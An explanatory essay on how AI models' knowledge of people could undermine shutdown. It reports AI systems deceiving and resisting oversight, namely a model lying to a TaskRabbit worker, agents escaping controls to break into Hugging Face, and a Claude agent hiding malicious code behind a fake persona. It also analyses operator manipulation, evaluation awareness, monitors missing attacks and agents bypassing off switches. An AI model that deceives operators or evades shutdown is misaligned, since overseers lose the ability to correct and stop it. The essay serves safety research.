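# How AI Models' Understanding of Human Psychology and Biology Could Weaken Our Ability to Shut Them Down

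## The off switch and the people who decide to use it

The off switch of an AI system is any means by which people can stop it, including cutting the power to a server, cancelling a password, withdrawing a product, and the human decision to do any of these things. Somebody has to notice a problem, believe that it is real, agree that stopping the system is the right response, and then stop it. Colleagues, bosses and salespeople often influence such decisions. Some AI researchers argue that AI systems will too, and that they will do it better as they learn more about human psychology and the biology underlying it. If they are right, a shutdown could fail even when all the equipment works, because the system could influence the people who decide whether to use it.

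An operator is a person with the authority or access to stop, restrict or retrain an AI system, such as an engineer on night duty or an executive who has to approve a costly outage.

### Stopping a deployed model

Most of the systems in question are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the program until it predicts well which word comes next in human writing. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and runs many copies at once in data centres. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run code or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one.

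Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, as of September 2026, companies have no single switch for shutting down a strong AI system. They can turn off individual servers, but such a system runs across many of them, so companies build layers of defence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, overhauled its procedure after July 2026, when its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitoring AI now reads the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

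Under that rule, hesitation is supposed to lead to a pause. For an agent to keep running, a responder would have to reach a definite wrong conclusion within half an hour, which is much harder to cause than hesitation. OpenAI eventually wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, which would remove the responder from the immediate decision. People would still set the thresholds, though, and presumably decide when to switch the agents back on.

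People also have to learn of a problem before they can respond to it. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, according to an Axios account of the company's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Other mechanisms cut off something an agent needs to run, though someone still has to decide to use them. A product from the software firm MuleSoft lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. A Washington think tank proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence.

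Who should decide when to shut down an AI system became a political question in September 2026. AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Anthropic told the BBC that kill switches may need to be mandatory. The British government rejected calls for one, according to Hale's *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'* (2026). In the US Senate, a Republican tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down any AI system that looked dangerous, but a single objection from a fellow Republican stopped it, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). If governments acquire such powers, ministers and officials will also be able to order a shutdown, and an AI system trying to avoid one would have more people worth influencing.

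### What a model learns from human writing

Geoffrey Hinton, the British computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues that predicting the next word really accurately requires understanding the sentences. He made this argument in an interview with the American programme *60 Minutes*, transcribed in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). If a husband in a novel finds a letter from his wife's lover, a program that has some internal stand-in for jealousy will predict the next page better than one that only counts words. The training text also includes medical textbooks, advice columns and, as Hinton said on the podcast One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), the diaries of serial killers.

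An AI system's human model is whatever inside it lets it predict what people believe, want, feel or will do. Some linguists, including Noam Chomsky and Emily Bender, deny that language models understand anything, and Hinton briskly dismisses their view. The shutdown argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only predictions good enough to act on, and a program could make those whether or not anyone calls it understanding.

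A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) describes an early example in which researchers had a model recruit workers from the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to screen out bots. When one worker asked whether the client was a bot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. When the researchers prompted the model for its reasoning, it wrote that it needed an excuse. The excuse was well chosen, since most people would feel awkward questioning a disability. However, the worker's only power over the model was to refuse one small job.

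### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The idea of controlling machines by switching them off is about as old as the computer. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk, Turing (1951) argued that it is reasonable to call digital computers brains. He also imagined, in passing, that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he expected humans as a species to feel humbled even then. He assumed that the people controlling the power would decide for themselves whether to turn it off.

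*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) dropped that assumption. It starts from an agent that acts to maximize its expected score on some measure, called its utility function. For almost any such measure, the agent scores more if it keeps operating, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody has built in a fear of death. The reason is instrumental, because staying on is a means to whatever goal the agent has, much as getting to an airport is a means to crossing the Atlantic (Hinton's example). The agent has the same kind of reason to protect its goal from correction, even if it can work out that its programmers meant to give it a different one.

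The paper calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction, and sets four minimum conditions. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers". It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or shut it down, including when it builds new agents or modifies itself. The second condition matters most here, because an agent could leave the off switch working and manipulate the people who decide whether to use it.

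A small model in the paper shows when that would pay. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down, and there is an even chance of a press. Its expected score is 5. Now suppose that a misleading progress report costs it 1 point of effort and cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent. The expected score becomes 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, so the agent misleads. In general, manipulation pays when

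d × (v − s) > p × k

where p is the chance that the programmers leave the button alone if the agent behaves normally, d is the amount by which manipulation raises that chance, k is its cost, v is the value of the task after paying that cost, and s is the score for shutting down. A better human model would presumably mean a larger d or a smaller k. (Later theory, such as the off-switch game, looks more closely at the operator's side of the decision.)

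The obvious fix is to raise s. In the example, the agent no longer gains from the misleading report once s exceeds 7.75. If s is too high, though, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose. Giving the two outcomes exactly equal value removes both incentives in this toy case, but Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements. They also doubted that penalizing deception would work, because the agent would then have a reason to look for ways to shape the programmers' beliefs that the penalty didn't cover.

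All of this applies to ideal score-maximisers. Developers do not write a utility function into a language model, and training produces a mixture of habits that may or may not resemble the pursuit of one goal. The result gives a reason to look for shutdown avoidance in real models, but experiments are needed to find out whether they show it.

### Hinton's answer to "just turn them off"

The 2015 paper explained why an AI system might resist being shut down and mentioned psychological manipulation as one of several ways it could do so. Hinton treated manipulation as the main one. In 2023, Scott Pelley of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him what he would say to someone who suggested simply turning malevolent systems off. Hinton replied, "They will be able to manipulate people, right?" He said they would be good at it because they would have learned from every novel ever written, from Machiavelli and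 from all the political connivances. When asked later in the interview why such systems would want to take over, Hinton said he was not claiming that it would happen, only that it was unclear whether anyone could stop them from ever wanting to.

Hinton has repeated the point since, with variations. On One Decision in July 2025, he called the off switch "the obvious sensible question", but said that a system more intelligent than people would talk to whoever was in charge of the big red button and warn them that "all these terrible things are gonna happen". It might also interfere with the machinery behind the button. That month in Shanghai, he compared people facing such agents to three-year-olds facing adults (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). At a Las Vegas conference in August, he compared AI systems to an adult bribing a child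 with candy, and proposed giving them something like a maternal instinct so that they would care about people even after outgrowing them (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*). In September 2026, he told CNN that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International. By November, he was comparing people to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

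The argument relies heavily on comparing operators to a three-year-old, which may not be fair to them. Unlike a three-year-old, operators can consult colleagues, written procedures and logs, and can decide to stop listening. But the comparison may also understate the risk, because a parent is usually on the child's side and an AI system may not be on the operator's. Hinton also said on One Decision that AI systems were then about as persuasive as a person and would become much more so, so his warning about the red button was a forecast.

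### Persuasion and manipulation

Hinton uses "persuade" and "manipulate" almost interchangeably, but the distinction matters because an operator who changes their mind for a good reason has not lost control. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, including by giving reasons they can inspect. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses.

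Suppose an engineer is about to stop an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database. The agent reports that stopping immediately will leave half the records unreadable, attaches the log, and says it can stop safely in ten minutes. The engineer reads the log, finds that it is accurate, and waits. In this case the agent has persuaded the engineer and probably helped the hospital. But if the agent made up the log, or noticed that this engineer panics at any mention of patients and wrote its message to cause that panic, it has manipulated the engineer. The engineer waits ten minutes in either case, and the two can look identical from the outside.

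Soares and colleagues run into the same difficulty in their mathematics. They formally describe a manipulative act as one that requires some sacrifice from the agent and makes a shutdown less likely. That description also fits an agent that takes extra trouble to make sure a new agent it builds is corrigible, and thereby helps convince the programmers, with good reason, that it is corrigible itself. Many true but selective statements fall between the clear cases, such as when a system mentions every drawback of a shutdown and none of the benefits.

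A real case from 2026 falls well outside that band. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described it at the lectures that Field covered. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub and encountered the project's human maintainer. The agent hid what it had done and created a second persona, posing as a user of the product, to help convince the maintainer that its request was reasonable. Like the TaskRabbit worker, the maintainer was an obstacle to the agent but could not switch it off.

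### The five steps

The argument from "models know a lot about people" to "people may fail to shut models down" has five steps. Any step could be wrong, and the following sections examine each one.

1. The model knows people well. Its human model has to fit the particular operator, at the particular moment, and a model that has learned how people behave in novels may be poor at that.
2. The knowledge gives influence. This is less automatic than it sounds. Psychologists know a great deal about people and do not win every argument at home.
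3. The influence reaches operators. It could do so directly, in a conversation or a progress report, or by way of users, voters and politicians who lean on the operator. A company can also keep the people who hold the switch away from the model's messages, or let a machine do the stopping.
4. The model has a motive or tendency to use it. Researchers call this propensity: how readily a model does something, as distinct from whether it can. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, might influence operators deliberately. A model that training has merely made eager to please might do it with no plan at all. Hinton allows that a more intelligent system whose main concern was human well-being might leave people safer, in an interview quoted by Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, but says that the main concern of present systems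 is whatever goal they have.
5. Safeguards do not catch it. Developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that models more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which is known as evaluation awareness and means that a dangerous ability could go undetected.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it sounds as a story. If each of the five steps has a generous 80 per cent chance of holding and the steps are independent, the whole chain has about a one in three chance. But the steps are probably not independent. People write the tests, and an AI that understands people well enough to predict what will influence an operator may also be able to predict what an examiner hopes to see. The fifth step is therefore more likely to hold if the first does.

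## The dispute over whether AI systems should model people

If knowledge of people is the first of the five steps, one way to prevent the later ones is to build AI systems that lack it. In early 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should try. Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. They did not think their arguments were decisive, but they wanted more people to work on this approach because nearly all the practical safety proposals of the time assumed that AI systems would model people.

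### Why approval counts for less when the system knows its reviewers

In their main example, an AI system designs the public transport for a new city. Engineers first run it on data for an invented city, then for some stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The engineers must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

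Kumar and Garrabrant say that this depends partly on what information the system has. If it has information about trains and roads but none about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If it also has information about what reviewers like, it may have found a design that appeals to them more than it serves the passengers.

A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let g be the share of the system's designs that are good, a the chance that reviewers approve a good design, and b the chance that they approve a bad one. The chance that an approved design really is good is then

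g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

Suppose half the designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of approved designs are good. If the system learns to make bad designs appealing, so that reviewers approve 60 per cent of them, only 60 per cent of approved designs are good, although the reviewers are as careful as before. Knowing the reviewers might also help the system explain its good designs, so that more of them are approved. But even if reviewers approved every good design, only about 63 per cent of approved designs would be good.

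Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit, and compare it to an exam. When students study only past papers instead of the subject, their marks increasingly reflect skill at passing exams rather than what they know. An operator deciding whether to stop an AI system is also an auditor, and a calm progress report is weaker evidence that all is well if the system knows what calms that operator.

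Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out the human model does not fully solve the problem. When reviewers catch a flawed design, engineers fix the system and try again, and after enough rounds the surviving version may have flaws the reviewers cannot see. They consider this a weaker pressure because it acts once per round of repairs, whereas a system with a human model can tailor every output to its audience.

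### Bugs, and how close modelling is to manipulating

Their other main worry is that engineers might have a correct theory of safe AI but introduce ordinary software errors when implementing it. A system's behaviour depends on what it knows, so a faulty system that knows a lot about people can go wrong in ways that involve them. In their toy example, the system's objective has a plus sign where it should have a minus. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences would work towards whatever people least want.

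A faulty system might also hide its activity or manipulate its operators, and a good model of their psychology would help it predict their mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook. This leads to the post's most disputed sentence: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space means all the systems engineers could build, with similar ones near each other. If a system that understands people is close to one that manipulates them, a small error could turn the first into the second.

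One reader replied that this sounded like magical thinking, and asked whether a police department should cancel a simple statistical model that predicts which cases detectives will solve because it is too close to a model that attempts the perfect crime. The example is a good argument against using closeness as a general rule, since the police model only produces a probability and can't act on it. But if an agent that writes to its operator can predict the operator's responses, it could draft a hundred messages, predict the response to each, and send whichever is most likely to keep it running. The danger of a model that predicts human behavior therefore seems to depend heavily on what the rest of the system does with its predictions.

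By 2021 Garrabrant had changed what he meant by closeness. He explained the change to Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) edited and published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. He now worried less that a system would slip from modelling people into manipulating them, and more that overseers would be unable to tell which it was doing. He thought that after twenty years of hard work, researchers might be able to look inside a very capable system and distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of their telling whether it was thinking about a person in order to help or to manipulate them. Overseers might therefore be able to enforce a ban on all thinking about people, but not a ban on only the harmful kind.

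The police example does not refute this version, because anyone can inspect a simple statistical model line by line. But this version depends on Garrabrant's pessimism about inspecting larger systems, which Shah did not share.

### Oversight teaches a system about its overseers

Shah expected the task to determine most of what a system learns about people. A system for physics needs to know little about them, unlike one for marketing. He was happy to steer AI towards tasks like physics, but he did not think the training method made much difference.

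Garrabrant persuaded Shah that grading a system's reasoning as well as its answers could teach it about people, because the grades reveal what people consider good reasoning. Grading only whether an answer is correct reveals almost nothing about the trainers. Shah said he had not appreciated this before. He guessed that grading the reasoning would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (a number he said he had made up) and add perhaps 1 per cent in a marketing system.

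But grading the reasoning is also one of the main ways to keep a system from going wrong. In his summary of the conversation, Shah gives this as the main argument against keeping AI systems ignorant of people. Designers who insist on ignorance must do without human oversight of how the system thinks, and that oversight could make AI much safer. A system that learns from results alone has to develop its way of reasoning through a process something like evolution, and may end up reasoning in ways that nobody can follow. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real risk, but he was unsure which risk was greater and wanted people to work on both. Shah thought the route with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed. Garrabrant did not think any plan he knew of was likely to succeed, which helps explain why he was keen to look at neglected ones.

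The two aims may conflict less than this suggests, since overseers can read a system's reasoning without using it for training, which gives the system no grades to learn from. But if engineers rebuild the system whenever they dislike what they read, they again favour flaws that reviewers cannot see.

### What a system without a human model could do

Shah's earlier reply to the 2019 post was mostly about usefulness. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. Twenty bits narrow a million possibilities to about one. The most useful system will be the one that gathers the most bits and interprets them correctly, and such a system will understand people very well. Shah compared the Siri of the day with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. A developer who settled for something like Siri would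 lose to a more ambitious competitor, so he thought that avoiding models of people would require either strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of everyone else.

Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded much of this. Public transport serves people, so even stating a transport problem involves describing them. Abstract puzzles also contain some information about the people who set them. And if a system could prove any theorem but knew nothing about what people want, it is not obvious how anyone would use it to improve the future.

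Understanding people is also part of serving them safely. The agent in the hospital example could warn the engineer about the unreadable records only because it had some idea that the engineer would care. An agent that does not know what misleads people may mislead them by accident, and nobody can train it to recognise and avoid manipulation without teaching it something about how people think.

Garrabrant proposed an AI system confined to science and engineering. His case was that such a system is possible, that it would be safer, and that it could do enough to get the world through the dangerous period. He thought these claims were still likely enough to all be true that the idea deserved a lot of attention. Shah was a little more doubtful about each claim. He agreed that narrow versions exist, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, but he doubted that a system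 could learn to do science in general without learning how to reason from people.

It was also unclear what the system would be for. Garrabrant's own example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a brain scanner, and run a huge hierarchy of simulated people who could consult one another about the problem.

Shah also raised an objection about systems far more intelligent than people. If a science system has goals, it will probably seek resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might then learn about them very quickly. He therefore considered the science-only approach less risky for systems somewhat smarter than people, and much more frightening beyond that. Garrabrant replied that he did not want anyone to rely on the approach forever.

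One reader of the conversation suggested a compromise, a system that understands people only as well as a five-year-old does but can handle physical problems of any difficulty. Nobody in the discussion knew how to build such a system, which would reverse Hinton's comparison by making the machine the child.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Kumar and Garrabrant noted in 2019 that a system trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop a model of humans than one trained in a computer-generated world. Developers later trained their leading systems on human text, which raises the question of whether they could still remove the information about people from it.

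Researchers have tried this with other subjects by deleting passages about a subject from the training data and training a model from scratch on the rest. They then measure how much the model learns about the subject when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller collection of text). Resistance to fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from models' training data. They drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. In one version they deleted every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training collection. In another, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The resulting models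 had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They did no better than chance on one form of a test of biological-threat knowledge, and about as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. They still had little knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. Methods that suppress knowledge after training typically fail within a few hundred steps.

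However, when the researchers gave a model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage perfectly well. An agent with a search tool could presumably find such passages itself.

A more precise method is to delete individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest model scored close to chance on two medical exams. On medical text, it performed like an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were deleted. The method worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

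When trained to refuse medical questions, the models that had never seen the medical words did so about twice as often as ordinary models. This is some evidence against the worry that a model must understand a subject to handle it safely.

How long the ignorance lasts depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an ordinary model does. A billion-parameter model trained without medical documents needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. They then added active suppression, following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that adjusted the model to predict medical text worse. That raised the requirement about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01 per cent of the tokens the model was trained on. O'Brien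 and colleagues found that the ignorance lasted far longer, but they tested knowledge of facts, and a model can probably learn to sound like a medical paper long before it learns much medicine.

Models trained only on scientific data avoid some of this trouble. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies systems that learn from protein sequences, which contain almost no information about what operators believe or want. Such systems can still be dangerous in other ways. The paper describes earlier work on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded certain viral genomes from its training data. In that work, fine-tuning the model on those genomes improved some abilities that have both helpful and harmful uses.

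### Could a filter remove psychology?

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to filter psychology or persuasion out of a language model's training data. Medicine is relatively easy to remove because it has its own vocabulary. Parts of psychology do too, so a filter could probably find most textbooks on cognitive bias and most interrogation manuals. But the model that made an excuse to the TaskRabbit worker needed only everyday knowledge of people, which is also found in novels and emails.

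A model may also learn a subject from small traces of it in the training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scraps of it on English web pages.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness. Two other groups had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. Persuasion seems to depend partly on facts and partly on tendencies, with much of the everyday skill consisting of tendencies, which filtering handles badly. O'Brien and colleagues also hoped that the cost of collecting specialist biological text would slow an attacker down, whereas text about people costs almost nothing to collect.

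Studies of how models work inside also suggest that the ability to model people would be hard to remove, though the evidence is modest. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on theory of mind (the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends) and on implied meaning, such as understanding "it's cold in here" as a request to shut the window. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted implied-meaning scores better than two tests of general language ability did. This fits the idea that both skills share internal mechanisms, but better models tend to be better at most things, and the researchers call their evidence suggestive.

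In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the parameters that most affected theory of mind in already trained models and replaced them with average values. Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of the parameters sharply reduced theory of mind, but it also damaged general language understanding in most of the models. The parameters were tied to how a model tracks word order, so Wu and colleagues may have damaged the models' reading in general. Their result also does not show what would happen to a model that had never learned about people.

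Even if a filter worked, there would still be a dispute over who decides what it removes. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that developers can use the same methods to suppress information, and that only organisations with substantial money, expertise and equipment can retrain a model from scratch. A filter for manipulation would have to handle material on the history of propaganda, most advertising and much of politics, and a government could have its own reasons for wanting that material removed.

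It might be more realistic for developers to remove only training data about their own staff, monitoring and shutdown procedures, which is closer to the specific knowledge an agent would need. But agents read internal messages and talk to their operators while they work, and the open-book result suggests that a model could use whatever it found there.

### What each side would have to show

Garrabrant's side needs a working example, which would mean training a system with little or no model of humans, getting valuable work out of it, and showing that this remains true after months of reading its operators' instructions. The audit argument is easier to test. Researchers could take two systems that are equally good at engineering, give only one of them information about its reviewers, and count how many bad designs each gets past them. If the counts were the same, the argument would be much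 weaker.

Shah's side has to show that oversight works on a system that knows its overseers well. Researchers could test this by training some copies of a model to manipulate and others to help, then asking overseers to tell them apart. The overseers would have to succeed with kinds of manipulation they had not practised on, and keep succeeding as the models got better at predicting the overseers.

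## How knowledge of a person changes the shutdown decision in theory

Shah expected any very useful AI system to understand people well. If he is right, what a system knows about its operator could weaken the off switch in two ways. First, a system that thinks it already knows what the operator wants has less reason to wait for the operator's decision, an effect computer scientists have modelled. Second, a system that knows what would make the operator press the switch can choose its reports to influence that decision. Economists have modelled the power that comes from choosing what to report.

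### The off-switch game

The agent in *Corrigibility* avoids shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its fixed goal. The agent in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead tries to do whatever is best for a particular human, but it does not know exactly what that is.

The agent, which they call a robot, is considering one action. The action is worth some amount U to the human, possibly a negative one. The human knows U, and the robot has only an estimate. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the human, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

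Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible, and π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the expected value of waiting. The second is the best the robot can expect without consulting anyone. If Δ is above zero, the robot waits.

Their Theorem 1 covers a perfectly rational human, who allows every good action and stops every bad one. In this case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot learns from the human's decision and loses nothing by deferring to it, because the human stops the robot only when stopping is better by the robot's own standard.

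This works because the human's decision depends on U. If the robot thought the decision was unrelated to U, like a lightning strike, it would never expect to gain by waiting. So a robot needs some model of the human to defer at all, which is a point against building systems that know nothing about people.

According to Corollary 1, if a robot is certain of U, waiting is its best option only if the human is perfectly rational. The robot has nothing to learn from the human's decision, so any chance that the human will make a mistake makes waiting worse than deciding for itself.

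### A helpful robot that stops waiting

Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human stops every bad action but also mistakenly stops 10 per cent of the good ones. If the robot acts at once, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it waits, it can expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 10, or 7.2. The robot therefore waits, because the human prevents the whole loss and blocks only a tenth of the gain.

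If the robot then learns more about what the human wants and becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 8.91. The robot therefore bypasses the same human.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Share of good actions the human could block before waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 7.2 | 50% |
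| 95% | 8.5 | 8.55 | about 11% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.91 | about 2% |

The last column shows how quickly the robot's tolerance for human error falls as its confidence rises. At 80 per cent confidence, it would defer to someone who wrongly blocked almost half of its good actions, but at 99 per cent it would defer only to someone who is nearly perfect, and few operators are that reliable.

This robot is trying to help. If its estimate of 99 per cent is accurate, bypassing the human leaves the human better off on average. The danger is that the estimate may be wrong. If the true figure is still 80 per cent, the robot gives up an average payoff of 7.2 for one of 4, and the human loses the chance to stop the one action in five that does serious harm.

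Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also looked at a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve, the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

where μ is the robot's average estimate of U, σ² measures its uncertainty, r measures how closely the human's decisions follow U, and c is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. A better human model can reduce σ², because the robot has less left to learn about what the human wants. It can also lower the robot's estimate of r, by revealing how often the human gets things wrong. Their example of a low r is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

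*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to any pattern of belief and error. Under its rule, the robot should act at once if the value it expects the human to block by mistake is greater than the harm it expects the human to prevent. In the example at 99 per cent, those amounts are 0.99 and 0.2, so the robot should act. The rule applies moment by moment, so a robot that knew its operator well might defer all day and then bypass the operator at four in the morning, when it expects more mistakes.

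Engineers could deliberately keep the robot uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If it is much less confident than the evidence warrants, it misses good opportunities, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A developer selling a capable general assistant would therefore have a commercial reason to reduce the uncertainty that makes it defer.

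"The Off-Switch Game" also notes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide what to do. Language models have many other sources, including the human writing they learned from.

### When the certainty is misplaced

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can make a machine certain when it shouldn't be. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general method behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and learns those preferences by watching what the person does.

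In Carey's example, a risky course of action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A modest alternative is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error, so it calculates 54 where it should calculate −50. Both of its possible values for the risky course, 2 and 54, are then higher than the value of the alternative, so nothing the human can tell it about their preferences will change its choice. The system also assumes that people occasionally give a wrong order at random, so it can only interpret an order to shut down as a mistake.

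The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and causes a loss of 50, so the average loss is 2.5, more than anyone can gain from the game. If engineers instead hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates, the human has a plan with an average payoff of 0.9. Carey concluded that the theorems about uncertain robots "are no substitute for a working shutdown button". A small piece of code that engineers can verify seems safer to rely on than the accuracy of everything the system believes about human values.

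Even that fails if the faulty system can avoid the situation where the human could give the order. Carey found that a large reward for shutting down backfires here too, and that making the system indifferent works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off but fails if avoiding the button leaves it slightly better off. In his example, the system takes another route to its goal, but keeping the operator from wanting to give the order would work just as well.

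In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) found that deference can also disappear if the game lasts more than one round, if the human is not fully rational, or if asking the human carries a penalty. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since a system that falls short of the ideal might still avoid the worst outcomes.

Developers could instead directly train language models to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could produce a stable disposition to accept correction. This disposition would not depend on the system remaining uncertain. Experiments would need to test whether it would survive in a system that was highly confident its operator was making a mistake.

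### What each side knows

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows. This is unrealistic for an agent that reads thousands of files an hour. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information the other lacks.

In their File Deletion Game, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

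| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the user stops it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, for an overall average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The user can then infer that any code awaiting approval is modern and stop it only where it would cause a crash, which raises the average payoff to 7/4. Under this arrangement, which is the best available, the assistant bypasses the user half the time, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

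Garber and colleagues also proved more generally that there is a best arrangement in which the AI never waits if it knows everything relevant that the human knows, and one in which it always waits if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. In the original game, the human's private knowledge was their own preferences. That advantage shrinks as the AI's model of the human improves.

Giving the human more information can make an AI defer less. In a version of the game with three operating systems, an assistant that always waited began running some code without asking once the user could see the full version number. Letting an AI send just one more message can also change it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Garber and colleagues built these examples to show what is possible in a single round with a rational human and no penalty for consulting the human. The examples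 don't show how often such cases arise in practice.

One of their results suggests how an assistant that wants only to help might come to manipulate its user. A busy user may not consider what the assistant's decision to ask implies. Giving such a user more information sometimes makes the joint outcome worse, so the assistant may have a reason to give less.

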